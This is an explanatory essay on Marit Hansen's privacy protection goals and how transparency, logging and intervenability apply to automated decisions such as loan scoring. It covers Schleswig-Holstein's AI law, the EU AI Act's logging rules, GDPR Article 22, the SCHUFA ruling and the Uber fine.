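# Marit Hansen on algorithmic transparency, explainability and intervenability in automated decisions

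## Marit Hansen and the six protection goals

Software now helps decide who gets a loan and what an insurance policy costs. Algorithmic transparency is the demand that people can find out how such systems work. Explainability is narrower and concerns how well anyone can say why a system produced a given output. Much of the debate about both comes from machine learning research. Data protection has a separate approach, which starts from the properties that any system handling personal data must have, whether or not it uses AI. The German computer scientist Marit Hansen helped develop this approach.

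Hansen joined the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein in 1995 (interview with Paula Bialski and Götz Bachmann, *The terms of anonymity*). The authority, known as the ULD, supervises public bodies and private companies and is also responsible for freedom of information. She was its deputy head in May 2015. That July, the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Pirates and the SSW, the party of the Danish and Frisian minorities, nominated her as commissioner (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag 2015, *Wahl der Landesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz*). The state premier welcomed her into office on 3 September (Albig 2015, *Rede von Ministerpräsident Torsten Albig zur Verabschiedung von Dr. Thilo Weichert*). In 2020 the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats joined the Social Democrats, the Greens and the SSW in nominating her again (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag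 2020, *Wahl der Landesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz*). According to ntv's *Ambrock soll Landes-Datenschutzbeauftragter werden*, dated 30 September 2026, Jens Ambrock is due to succeed her soon, but it is unclear whether he has taken over yet.

Before the protection goals, Hansen worked on vocabulary. By 2000, she recalled in the interview, the authority knew how badly lawyers and computer scientists could misunderstand each other. Even "anonymisation" was defined differently in Schleswig-Holstein's data protection act and the federal one. With Andreas Pfitzmann, a computer scientist in Dresden, she wrote a paper defining terms such as anonymity and unlinkability, and the two revised it in public until 2010. After Pfitzmann died, she stopped revising it, partly because the head of a supervisory authority cannot easily redefine words used in the law she enforces, and changes to the paper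 "could become political".

### What a protection goal is

A protection goal is a property that a system must have, stated generally enough to apply to any system. Engineers use it first to derive safeguards and later to check whether those safeguards work. IT security has used three such goals since the early 1980s, according to Zwingelberg and Hansen's *Privacy Protection Goals and Their Implications for eID Systems* (2012). Confidentiality means that unauthorised parties cannot access the data or the services that process them. Integrity means that nobody can change the data or services without authorisation or without leaving a trace. Availability means that those who need the data and services can access them in time and in a usable form. Encryption supports confidentiality, digital signatures support integrity, and backups support availability.

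These goals protect data against intruders and accidents, but they do much less to protect people against the organisation that holds the data. A company can meet all three and still merge its customers' records into profiles that the customers know nothing about.

One earlier attempt to fill the gap was a privacy class in Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying computer security. In 1999 the class had entries for anonymity, pseudonymity, unlinkability and unobservability. Zwingelberg and Hansen write that in practice it never reached the standing of the classic three protection goals. Hansen was one of several people who contributed to the extension that did catch on, but others published first. Pfitzmann and Martin Rost set out new protection goals for data protection in a German journal article in 2009, and Rost and Kirsten Bock developed them in another in 2011. The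 idea spread from a few researchers and the German commissioners' offices to some lawmakers, and from there into work on an international privacy standard.

The list was appealing partly because security engineers and lawyers could both use it. Engineers already thought in protection goals, and lawyers routinely weigh conflicting interests. But Zwingelberg and Hansen insist that the goals do not settle whether a system is lawful. Someone has to find the legal basis separately, and the law and the risks of the particular case then determine how much each goal counts.

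Their example is a set of statistics on energy use by region. If nobody can link the figures to a household, they may not be personal data at all, and confidentiality may hardly matter, while integrity and availability do. Unlinkability still matters because someone could combine the figures with personal data. Intervenability also matters, in case someone starts to sort people by where they live. Some countries forbid sending fine-grained energy data abroad because a foreign government could infer preparations for war from it. In those countries, the same statistics need more confidentiality, or less integrity, because the publisher has to blur the numbers before releasing them.

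### Unlinkability, transparency and intervenability

The generally used definitions of the six protection goals come from *Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering*, a paper that Hansen, Meiko Jensen and Rost presented at a workshop in May 2015.

Unlinkability means that nobody can link privacy-relevant data "across domains that are constituted by a common purpose and context". For instance, a hospital's records should not end up in an employer's files. This definition is broader than the technical one in Hansen's paper with Pfitzmann, which concerned whether a network observer could tell that two items belonged together. It includes the legal rule that an organisation may use data only for the purpose for which it collected them. The simplest way to achieve unlinkability is not to hold the data.

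Transparency requires that all privacy-relevant processing "can be understood and reconstructed at any time". This covers the legal, technical and organisational setting, so publishing a description of the software would not be enough. Hansen and colleagues list auditability, reproducibility and accountability as near-synonyms of transparency, and logging and documentation among the techniques for achieving it.

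Intervenability means that "intervention is possible concerning all ongoing or planned privacy-relevant data processing". This covers both a person having a wrong entry corrected and a company halting a faulty process. The authors list manual override of automated decisions among the techniques for intervenability.

An automated decision about a person is privacy-relevant processing, so the second definition implies that someone must be able to understand and reconstruct it, and the third that someone must be able to intervene. This is an inference, since the definitions mention neither algorithms nor reasons for individual outcomes. They also don't specify who must have these abilities. The version of the second definition that Zwingelberg and Hansen used three years earlier was more specific. It said that "all parties involved" should comprehend the conditions of the processing before,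 during and after it, and should afterwards be able to learn exactly what happened. The 2015 version adds the requirement that the processing can be reconstructed, but it might be met if an auditor with full records could understand a loan refusal and the person refused could not.

### Three axes

Hansen and colleagues arrange the six goals as a six-pointed star, with each goal facing its opposite. The ends of each axis are extremes that no sensible designer would aim for.

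| Axis | At one end | At the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality and availability | No access to data or services, or only for authorised entities | Full access for everybody |
| Integrity and intervenability | No changes to data or process; the processor sets the terms | Every kind of change; the individual sets the terms |
| Unlinkability and transparency | No linkable data, no disclosure of the process; "need to know" | All data linkable, the process fully disclosed; "want to know" |

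Medical records show the conflict on the first axis. A record that only the treating doctor can open is well protected, but staff at another hospital can't read it if the patient arrives there unconscious. Health systems therefore use "break-glass" procedures, which make a limited exception to confidentiality by giving emergency staff privileged access and logging its use.

Zwingelberg and Hansen use an archive to illustrate the conflict between integrity and intervenability. An archive that is meant to be complete must not let anyone tamper with it, but the same protection hinders the archivist when the law requires them to erase personal data.

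On the third axis, unlinkability means keeping knowledge in separate places, while full transparency would require someone to bring it together. For example, when Zwingelberg and Hansen compared European electronic identity card systems, Sweden and Estonia had built the existing national identification number into theirs, while the German card carried only its own serial number. Using one number everywhere makes it easy to trace a citizen's data through many databases, which would help anyone trying to reconstruct what happened to them, but it makes it just as easy to build a profile of that citizen.

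At least in some cases, these conflicts are less deep than the star makes them appear. Integrity, as defined, rules out only unauthorised or undetected changes, so a correction that the controller (the organisation answerable for the processing) approves and records does not violate it. The 2012 paper treats linking in a similar way, as something that should be possible for authorised parties and impossible for others. Deciding who is authorised to do what therefore removes much of the tension.

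Some conflict between transparency and unlinkability remains, because anyone who wants to reconstruct a decision about a person later must keep a record that links the person, the data and the outcome. The axes are also a simplification, because the goals overlap. Hansen and colleagues list access control, for example, as a technique for confidentiality, integrity and unlinkability. They conclude that the goals have proved very useful to implementers, lawyers, authorities and users, though they helped to build the scheme themselves.

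### Why systems should have these properties

Hansen justifies the protection goals on political grounds first and technical grounds second. She did so most directly in *The Art of Intervenability for Privacy Engineering* (Hansen, 2015), a talk she gave on her own five days after the joint presentation. In it, she calls intervenability a requirement of democratic societies. Her first argument rests on the *Rechtsstaat*, the German counterpart to the rule of law, meaning a state in which citizens have legally based liberties and can go to court over them. She adds that a democratic state depends on the participation of all its citizens and draws its legitimacy from respect for each person's liberty. She lists the right to have one's data corrected alongside the rights to vote, to petition the European Parliament and to complain to the European Ombudsman.

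The second ground is informational self-determination. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derived this right from the constitution in its 1983 judgment on the national census. The right lets individuals decide, in principle, who learns what about them and how others use that information.

Both grounds support intervenability directly. In the talk, Hansen argues for transparency less directly and only in a side remark. She says that intervention works best with sufficient transparency, but that a lack of transparency can itself be a reason to intervene. People need to know at least how they can intervene. So she does not require people to understand a system before they object to it. This matters for opaque algorithms, although the talk does not apply the point to them.

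In the interview with Bialski and Bachmann, Hansen rejects the idea that self-determination means leaving everyone to look after their own data. "Who can really defend himself against so many data controllers?" she asks. She contrasts an American view, in which whoever discloses information bears the responsibility, with a European one, in which the controller has to give guarantees and prove that it deserves trust, and faces lawsuits or fines if it does not.

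Ten years after the talk, the argument from power had become central. In *Freiheit by Design in digitalen Infrastrukturen* ("freedom by design in digital infrastructures"), Hansen, Baur and Bieker (2025) define freedom as a defence against unjustified power and its abuse. They write about infrastructure, meaning systems that other systems depend on, such as cloud services. They argue that the less people can avoid an infrastructure, the more data its operator can collect and the more influence the operator can exert.

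Efficiency is the most common argument for automating public administration, but the chapter argues that it is not an end in itself, and that appealing to it leaves open what should become more efficient and for what purpose. Democracy and the rule of law are not efficient and are not supposed to be. Negotiation, rights of objection and oversight exist so that no single body can push through its aims unchallenged and unchecked. If that is right, the fact that a right to object slows the system down is not an argument against it.

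A difficulty with this argument is that slowness can also protect the powerful, and the chapter itself supplies the evidence. According to the chapter, large technology companies profit from slow proceedings: they launch a service before anyone has assessed the risks, deny the harm, release information late and then say that a judgment no longer fits the current version. The remedies it considers include a shorter route through the German courts and a fast track at the EU's Court of Justice. The argument therefore holds up better as a claim about purpose than as a defence of delay. Objection and control should be as quick as possible, but their worth should not be judged by their speed.

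In the other argument relevant to automated decisions, Hansen, Baur and Bieker write that leaving out a function is a design decision too, and that "there is no non-design". Developers constantly decide what the default settings are and what users can configure, and adding a missing function later can be difficult, expensive or even impossible. The chapter does not apply this argument to systems that score loan applicants, but there it would mean that a missing log or a missing way to override the score is something the developers chose and have to answer for.

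The authors' main worry about AI is who can still be held to account. AI runs on cloud services and is becoming infrastructure for other organisations' applications. An operator may build a product from many suppliers' services but have little influence over any of them. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, places duties on controllers and the processors who work for them, but not on a manufacturer that only supplies the technology. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which should make it easier for controllers to get the information they need for their own risk assessments. The authors consider this an inadequate substitute for duties under the GDPR, and they object that the Act deals mainly with single products and covers infrastructure at most indirectly.

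They also doubt that openness alone is a remedy. Open-source code gives users more scope for control, but it does not guarantee correct code or good values, and they put more weight on being able to replace a component without disproportionate effort. For AI, they suggest, fair infrastructure could mean choosing decentralised and specialised systems that take more work to train, instead of large general models "developed with questionable methods". They base this on concerns about dependence and concentrated power, and do not claim that a specialised system would be easier to explain.

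## Transparency, logging and documentation

People can hold a bank or a public authority to account for an automated decision only if they can find out how it was made. Under Hansen's definition, processing is transparent only if people can both understand it and reconstruct it.

### Understanding and reconstructing

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by adding up points for income, length of employment and past repayments. Anyone can understand the scheme from a one-page description, but if the bank overwrites the applicants' data after each decision, nobody can reconstruct why a particular person was rejected. A large neural network can have the opposite problem. With the stored inputs and an exact copy of the model, an auditor can often reproduce a score but still be unable to say what in the application produced it. Better record-keeping won't solve this second problem, which is the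 subject of research on explainable AI.

A case from 2025 shows why the legal and organisational setting belongs in the definition. Hansen's authority, the ULD, fined three banks a total of more than €250,000, according to its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026 des Unabhängigen Landeszentrums für Datenschutz Schleswig-Holstein* (2026). The banks had given an outside contractor several thousand customer records. The contractor analysed customers' payments, basic data and where they lived to predict who would be receptive to which products. The banks dropped the project before any advertising went out, after another state's authority had warned against it, but the ULD still fined them because they had no legal basis for the analysis and, in particular, no valid consent. An auditor could not have discovered this by inspecting the model's code and had to know who had passed which data to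 whom, and on what grounds.

Hansen's definition implies a fairly long list of what someone needs to reconstruct a single decision, though she does not spell it out. Suppose a bank refused an applicant who scored 58 because it required 60. The bank needs the data that went into the score and the source of each item, since a wrong entry may have come from a credit agency. It needs to know which version of the model ran, because a retrained one might have given the same person 61. It also needs the threshold that applied that day, which a manager can change without touching the model. The output has to be on file as a number, or nobody can tell a near miss from a hopeless case. The time of the decision shows whether it came before or after a correction to the data. If an employee confirmed the refusal, the record should name that person and preferably show what they had in front of them, because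 otherwise the bank can describe a single click as a human review.

These entries belong in a log, which grows with every decision. The developers and the bank write the documentation before they put the system to use. It covers the system's purpose, the training data, the test results, and the risks they foresaw and what they did about them. An auditor needs both records, because the log may show that the threshold was 60, but only the documentation can show whether anyone had a reason for choosing it. The documentation describes the system the bank meant to run, so the auditor also needs the log to check whether that system was the one that turned the applicant down.

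### From transparency to an audit

Hansen barely argues for the step from transparency to auditable systems. Hansen (2015), in *Protection Goals for Privacy Auditing and Privacy Engineering*, a talk she gave in Stockholm that October, again simply lists auditability as another word for transparency. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. People must be able to understand and reconstruct all privacy-relevant processing at any time. Hansen states this in her definition.
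2. An automated decision about a person is privacy-relevant processing. She does not say so outright, but she presupposes it when she counts manual override as a technique for intervenability.
3. Nobody can reconstruct a past decision without records from the time. Her choice of logging and documentation as techniques comes close to saying this.
4. Someone independent can get at the records and knows what to compare them with. The definition says nothing about this.

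Hansen's talk partly supplies the missing premise by presenting an audit procedure from the handbook of the Standard Data Protection Model, a method that the German data protection authorities were developing. The auditor first establishes the context: who the controller is, whom the data are about, what the processing is for and how the data flow. The auditor then examines the law, including the legal basis and the balance between the controller's interests and those of the people affected, before turning the abstract protection goals into specific ones for this case. Some of these are quantitative, such as how quickly data must be available, and others are qualitative, such as who may have access. The auditor compares these targets with the safeguards in place and checks whether the safeguards work. The authority can then ask for further measures, or impose sanctions if missing safeguards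 have led to serious violations.

For the loan system, this would mean deciding what the log should contain before opening it. The auditor could then pick a few refusals and ask the bank to reconstruct them, which is a harder test than asking whether the bank keeps a log.

Hansen also warns against adopting the methods of IT security unchanged. Textbook risk management offers four ways to deal with a risk: avoid it, reduce it, share it with others or accept it. She asks whether this still works when the risk is a violation of a basic right, and notes that a risk-based approach "can be problematic". In the loan case, a bank can insure itself against lawsuits from people it has wrongly refused, but the insurance does nothing for those people. Her audit takes the individual's perspective, so it gives little weight to the bank's willingness to accept a risk.

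Even good records are of little use if nobody reads them. In 2025 the ULD received 2,276 written complaints, almost 40 per cent more than the year before. It opened only two new audits without a prior complaint, one of a public body and one in the private sector, down from 22 the previous year, though it also continued many older ones. A supervisor that relies mainly on complaints will tend to miss systems whose effects people don't notice, which can easily include scoring models. The state's court of audit and the ULD are now drafting a guide to auditing AI systems. It is meant to combine the requirements of the GDPR and the EU's AI Act with recognised criteria for trustworthy AI.

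Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel that advised the federal government, proposed more far-reaching supervision in its October 2019 report. Hansen was a member, but the report is collective and does not show her view of each recommendation. The commission sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by the harm they could do. It saw no need for special rules at the lowest level. At the second it proposed measures such as publishing a risk assessment and checks after the fact, and at the third it added approval before use. For the fourth it suggested a live interface through which supervisors could monitor a system continuously, and for the fifth a complete or partial ban.

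The commission also wanted more precise rules on documenting and logging data sets and models. Operators of sensitive applications should log program runs that could cause lasting harm and describe their data and models so that a supervisory authority's staff can understand them. Hansen's definition leaves open who must be able to understand the processing, and the commission chose the professional auditor over the person affected.

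### Logs as personal data

A log that allows someone to reconstruct a loan refusal also records the applicant's income, their debts and the date they needed money, much of which the bank might otherwise have deleted. The names and times in the log also show how fast each employee works and how often they disagree with the machine's output. Hansen does not discuss this in the Stockholm talk, but it is an example of the conflict between transparency and unlinkability.

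The talk nevertheless covers most of the available remedies, but as techniques for other protection goals. One is to restrict access to the log, if necessary by requiring two people to act together. This works well against a curious colleague, but less well against police with a court order or the organisation itself, which writes the access rules and can change them. Checking who has read the log also requires keeping a second log.

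Deleting entries after a fixed period limits the damage, but it conflicts with the words "at any time" in the definition, which, taken literally, would forbid the bank from ever deleting anything. A sensible period would cover at least the time in which the applicant can object or sue. Discrimination is harder to deal with, because it may show up only across thousands of decisions over several years. The bank could keep a reduced data set to detect it, but could then no longer reconstruct the individual cases.

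Pseudonyms replace applicants' names with codes, and someone other than the auditor keeps the key. The auditor can then look for patterns without learning who the applicants are. But someone must be able to reverse the pseudonym so that an applicant who objects can have their case reviewed. The remaining details can also identify a person, since few people in a small town share the same income, employer and date of application. Blurring those details makes identification harder, but the auditor needs them to recalculate the score.

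Another way to limit exposure is to let an authority check on people's behalf. In 2025 several allotment gardeners complained to the ULD because they could not tell what their neighbours' cameras were recording. In the cases it examined, the evidence showed that the cameras covered only their owners' plots. The complainants got their answer without needing access to the pictures. A refused loan applicant could benefit in the same way, provided they trust the authority and it has time to examine their case.

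None of these remedies removes the conflict. A designer can reasonably offer reconstruction only by certain people and for a certain time, which is less than the definition requires.

### Schleswig-Holstein's law on AI in public administration

Hansen's home state has had its own law on the subject, the *IT-Einsatz-Gesetz* ("IT deployment act"), since March 2022. The state government gave its reasons in the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Digitalisierung und Bereitstellung von offenen Daten* (2021). It wrote that opaque decisions leave the people affected unsure of their legal position, and that administrative action must be transparent if anyone is to check it. It also worried about algorithms that change over time and about prejudices in training data, and it wanted a human to be responsible for each decision. The law is not Hansen's work, since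 the government drafted it and the parliament passed it, but the government's reasoning is close to hers and makes explicit that checking requires transparency, which she leaves implicit.

The law bans authorities from using the technology to exert physical force, assess people's personality or work performance, predict crime or identify crowds by their biometric features. They also may not let the technology issue administrative decisions that leave room for discretion. For other uses, the law distinguishes three levels of automation. An assistance system prepares material for an employee, who decides whether to use that material. With "delegation", the system handles a task permanently and can decide foreseeable cases alone. An "autonomous" system can also decide in unforeseen situations. Authorities must do more to keep control at higher levels, including having methods for checking and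 tracing decisions.

An authority must disclose the algorithm and the data behind it, and describe in plain language how it works and reaches decisions. Each decision must carry a notice stating that AI was involved and to what extent. At the two higher levels, a written or electronic administrative decision is void if this notice is missing or incomplete. The authority must also carry out an impact assessment before the system is first trained or used, even if it processes no personal data.

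As a basis for reconstructing a single decision, the law is patchier:

| What reconstruction needs | What the 2022 law requires |
|---|---|
| Input data and their source | Documentation of source, supplier, context and time of collection for the data used in development and operation |
| Model version | The ability to return to a working version after an unwanted change, but no record of which version made each decision |
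| Threshold | Disclosure of the algorithm and its decision logic, subject to exceptions |
| Output and time | No specific logging rule |
| Reviewer | Every decisive step must be attributable to an employee at any time |

The law leaves detailed logging duties to an ordinance that the responsible ministry is allowed but not required to issue. An authority that forgets the notice therefore risks having its decision declared void, but the law sets no comparable penalty for a missing log.

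That gap matters for the law's *KI-Rüge*, or "AI objection". Anyone who receives a decision based on one of the two higher levels of automation has a month to demand, free of charge, that a human review it. If the objection concerns an administrative act, the authority must treat the original act as never announced, and only a human may issue a new one. The reviewer must also check any preparatory information that the AI processed, which is hardly possible if nobody kept it. People can go straight to other legal remedies instead, but they can then no longer use the AI objection.

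Employees must also take over a case in progress if the applicant points to circumstances that rule out automated handling. A committee of the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag inserted the word "weighty" before "circumstances", its only change to this part of the bill. Applicants therefore have to meet a stricter standard, and the authority judges whether they have met it.

The duty of disclosure also has a weakness, because it gives way to personal data protection, the rights of third parties and public interests in secrecy, though the authority has to say which ground applies. A software company's trade secrets could fall under the rights of third parties. In its 2021 bill, the government complained that it could not see what proprietary software such as Windows 10 was doing in the background. Land Schleswig-Holstein (2023) later cited the new law as its legal basis for using ChatGPT in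 the administration. It described this as the start of a fundamental change in how the state makes decisions, even if the effects were still minimal. An authority can publish how and for what purposes it uses ChatGPT, but it can't disclose the model, which OpenAI keeps secret.

In March 2026 the government proposed the *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung* (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, 2026), a package of amendments that would rename the law the *Künstliche-Intelligenz-Einsatz-Gesetz*, because under the old title many people did not know that its rules existed. A new sentence would explain that the law supplements the EU's AI Act, mainly on administrative procedure and organisation, where the EU has limited powers. The duties of disclosure, documentation and review would not change, and the logging ordinance would remain optional.

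Other parts of the package may matter more for transparency. Authorities would be allowed to reuse personal data that another body had collected for a different purpose, if they need the data for their work and this avoids collecting them twice. Applicants could let an authority fetch a certificate directly from the office that issues it. Both offices would have to log such transfers in a way that helps an auditor check whether they were lawful. In Hansen's terms, the state would compensate for some loss of unlinkability with transparency. The log can reveal an improper transfer, but only after it has happened. The bill would also let authorities refuse freedom-of-information requests on grounds of the state's information security, an exception that could cover technical details of AI systems. The bill was still before parliament in July 2026, when the digital policy association D64 submitted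 its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung* (2026) for a hearing.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act is more specific about logging than the state law. A high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. High-risk systems include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or decide on public benefits. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and let the provider and the organisation using the system monitor how it works. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

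This falls short of Hansen's definition in one respect, because Article 12 is aimed at the safety of the system as a whole. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. It has no such list for credit scoring, so a provider could comply with a log that shows malfunctions clearly but omits the threshold used in an individual case. But the provider has to build in the logging, which is the kind of duty on manufacturers that Hansen, Baur and Bieker find missing from the GDPR.

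The duty's start date is less clear. The Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, set 2 August 2026 for these high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date depends on how the EU's legislators acted on that proposal. At the end of 2025 it was also undecided whether the data protection commissioners of the German states would enforce the AI Act, and the ULD expected a decision during 2026. Either way, the commissioners remain responsible under the GDPR for personal data in AI systems.

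## Intervenability, human intervention and Article 22 of the GDPR

Intervenability is meant to ensure that someone can change the outcome of a decision. A complete log may show that a bank refused an applicant a loan because it had recorded the wrong income, but the refusal stands until someone changes it.

### Who can intervene, when and how

In her 2015 talk on the subject, Hansen names three parties who may need to intervene: the data subject (the person the data are about), the controller and the supervisory authority. Data subjects can have their data corrected, erased or blocked, withdraw their consent and object to some kinds of processing. Controllers can change or halt their own processes, but only if they keep control over their suppliers. For example, a company that rents cloud services has to check that the provider does not obstruct the rights of the company's customers.

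Meis and Heisel's *Understanding the Privacy Goal Intervenability* turns Hansen's goal into a list of requirements for software engineers. It includes powers, taken from a draft of the GDPR, that let an authority intervene from outside. The authority can demand information, order the correction or erasure of unlawfully processed data, ban processing and stop transfers abroad. In the loan case, the applicant can ask the bank to reconsider one refusal, the bank can change the threshold for everyone, and the authority can shut the system down.

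Hansen says less about timing. Her definition covers "ongoing or planned" processing, and beside it she asks only "Always?" and "How quickly?" The answer presumably depends on the harm. Correcting a wrong entry in a mailing list can wait a week, but a driver loses income every day that an app blocks their account. Because the definition includes planned processing, it also covers intervention before a decision takes effect.

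Several of the techniques Hansen lists are relevant to automated decisions. The most direct is manual override, which lets an employee replace the system's result with another. For this to work at a bank, the employee needs the authority to grant a loan the system has refused, and the system must not restore the refusal the next time it runs. Hansen relates manual override to the logged break-glass access that hospitals allow in emergencies, and she stresses that such access is the exception. That makes it an imperfect model for lending, since the system would still decide all the ordinary cases.

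A stop button halts the whole process. If a bank discovers that its model has misread every applicant's income since Monday, it needs to stop the model before anyone reviews individual refusals.

A help desk gives people a single point of contact, which is useful when several companies have handled their data and it's unclear which one made the mistake. Hansen warns that the help desk should not also become a single place where data accumulates. She says it must prove its identity to callers, but leaves open whether and how callers should prove theirs.

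People who cannot resolve a dispute with the controller can complain to an authority, go to arbitration or court, or turn to the press. Proof makes all of this easier, so Hansen calls it an engineering task to provide "all parties involved with evidence". A log that only the bank can read would not be enough, but the bank could, for example, send the applicant a receipt with the data used, the result and the time.

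Hansen also explains why privacy engineers had written so little about intervenability. It is hard to formalise and measure, and the IT system alone often can't provide it. It also needs a running system with clear responsibilities, so a prototype is of little use. Researchers can test an encryption scheme in a laboratory, but they can't find out there whether a busy bank clerk will dare to overrule a model.

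### The home that nobody can switch off

Hansen's hardest example is a home with sensors and video cameras, perhaps even sensors in the bed. A monitoring service watches for emergencies, such as a resident who falls and does not get up. The residents can't switch any of it off, because the operator fears liability if something happens while the system is off. Hansen asks what this means for the privacy of residents, guests and carers.

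Intervenability would require a way to turn off the sensors and cameras temporarily, but Hansen points out that this would shift the liability. Suppose a resident turns off the bathroom camera while a carer washes her, forgets to turn it back on and falls that evening without setting off an alarm. Her family may blame the operator for offering the switch, but the operator will say she chose to use it. Exercising her right to intervene has made her less safe and may have lost her a claim for damages.

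Hansen does not resolve the case. A designer could reduce the risk by having the camera come back on after half an hour, or by leaving the bed sensor running while the camera is off. The operator could log each deactivation as evidence for a later dispute, though the log would reveal when the resident wanted privacy. A guest can't accept the risk on the resident's behalf, and may not know there is a camera.

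In lending, it is the bank that loses money if a clerk overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults. The bank therefore has a reason to make overrides rare, just as the operator of the sensors has a reason not to offer a switch, and each of them designs the means of intervention.

### Objecting without an explanation

Meis and Heisel regard transparency as a prerequisite for intervenability because people must know how a system processes their data and what they can do about it before they can act. Hansen requires only that people know how they can intervene, and she accepts a lack of transparency as a reason to intervene.

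Hansen agrees with Meis and Heisel that people who don't know they can object won't object. They differ on whether people also need to know about the processing itself. If a refused applicant had to understand the score before challenging it, the bank could prevent challenges by keeping the score obscure. Hansen's position avoids this problem because it implies, though she does not say so, that a person may contest an automated decision without first getting an explanation.

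However, Hansen also notes that people who use legal means need proof of the point at issue. An applicant who doesn't know why the bank refused her can hardly prove that its reason was wrong, but she can send in her payslips and ask someone to look again. The bank's duty to provide evidence then requires it to produce its records. Her objection can still start a review if she hasn't received an explanation, but she has to guess which documents will help. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the purpose of an explanation under the Dutch data protection authority's draft is to let people check the data and use their rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision.

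### What Article 22 requires

EU law has restricted automated decisions since 1995. Hansen discussed the rule in force when she gave her talk, Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC. She summed it up as "not allowed", with exceptions where suitable safeguards existed, such as arrangements that let people put their point of view. Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15 in May 2018.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest "solely" on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract is a legal effect. The GDPR's example of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

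Such decisions are lawful only if one of three exceptions applies:

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards, as Schleswig-Holstein's does with its AI objection. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

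The old directive's only example of a safeguard was the chance to put one's view. The GDPR adds a human who can act on that view and a right to challenge the decision, which brings it closer to Hansen's goal. The consent exception fits her ideas less well. She said of the American "notice and choice" approach that a "take it or leave it" choice is usually not an appropriate intervention. The same criticism seems to apply if an applicant can get a loan only by agreeing to automated scoring.

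Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, which could mean that the ban applies only when someone invokes it. The EU's data protection authorities rejected this reading in their 2017 guidelines and treated the article as a prohibition. This makes a considerable difference in practice, because people often don't know that a machine decided their case and so are unlikely to invoke the right. Under a prohibition, a company must have a valid exception before it starts making these decisions.

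In August 2026, the Dutch authority enforced the prohibition by fining Uber €824,990,000. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," said the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). A later review can restore an account, but by then the driver has already lost income. The authority also found that Uber had not sufficiently informed drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped the violations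 but has appealed.

### When a score is a decision

In her talk, Hansen asked, "How can individuals intervene?" She was describing cases in which data about a person pass through several organisations, each of which adds something, and the person ends up with worse credit terms or no insurance. Different parties may be responsible at each step, and Article 22 did not obviously solve this problem.

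The EU's Court of Justice answered part of this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. The agency can therefore say that it decides nothing, and the bank can say that it does not know how the score was calculated. The court held that the score can be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to a Dutch government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, this applies even if a human at the bank formally takes the final decision.

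People can therefore exercise their Article 22 rights against the agency too, which is in a better position than the bank to correct the score. But the ruling sets no threshold for how much reliance on the score is too much. If a bank refuses all 40 applicants who fall below its cut-off, it clearly draws strongly on the score. This is less clear if a clerk studies their payslips and grants 15 of them a loan. An outsider would need the bank's records to find out which happened.

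Even after the ruling, Article 22 does not apply to a decision in which a human meaningfully takes part, and neither does its right to contest the outcome. Hansen's intervenability covers such decisions too, because it concerns all privacy-relevant processing. By her definition, an applicant should still have some way to intervene if a clerk refuses them after carefully considering a score.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

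In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, made a similar criticism.

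The member states resisted. In April 2026, a note from the presidency of the Council, which represents them, kept the prohibition with limited exceptions (the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026)), but it loosened the contract exception through a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law. Under the recital, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a bank with trained loan officers may struggle to show that it needs automated decisions. With the recital, the officers' ability to decide would no longer be enough to rule out the exception. Protection would then depend more on the safeguards, above all human review after the decision.

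The April text was a draft, and the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, but the German objections reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) concern cookie rules, not automated decisions. The European Parliament is due to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only after that. Article 22 applies unchanged until negotiations finish.

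### Whether human review works

All of this assumes that a human reviewer makes a difference. A sceptic would reply that reviewers mostly confirm the automated decision, so the applicant gets the same refusal from a person. Controllers may prefer this arrangement because it looks like human involvement and costs little.

*Meaningful Human Intervention*, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority put out for consultation in March 2025, gives evidence for scepticism about human intervention. It cites a British study which found that London police trusted live facial recognition about three times as often as its reliability justified, and 2021 work by Green and Chen in which people were more likely to judge something a risk when they saw an algorithm's risk score. In another study, workers checking posts flagged by an algorithm on a large social network typically had a few seconds for each.

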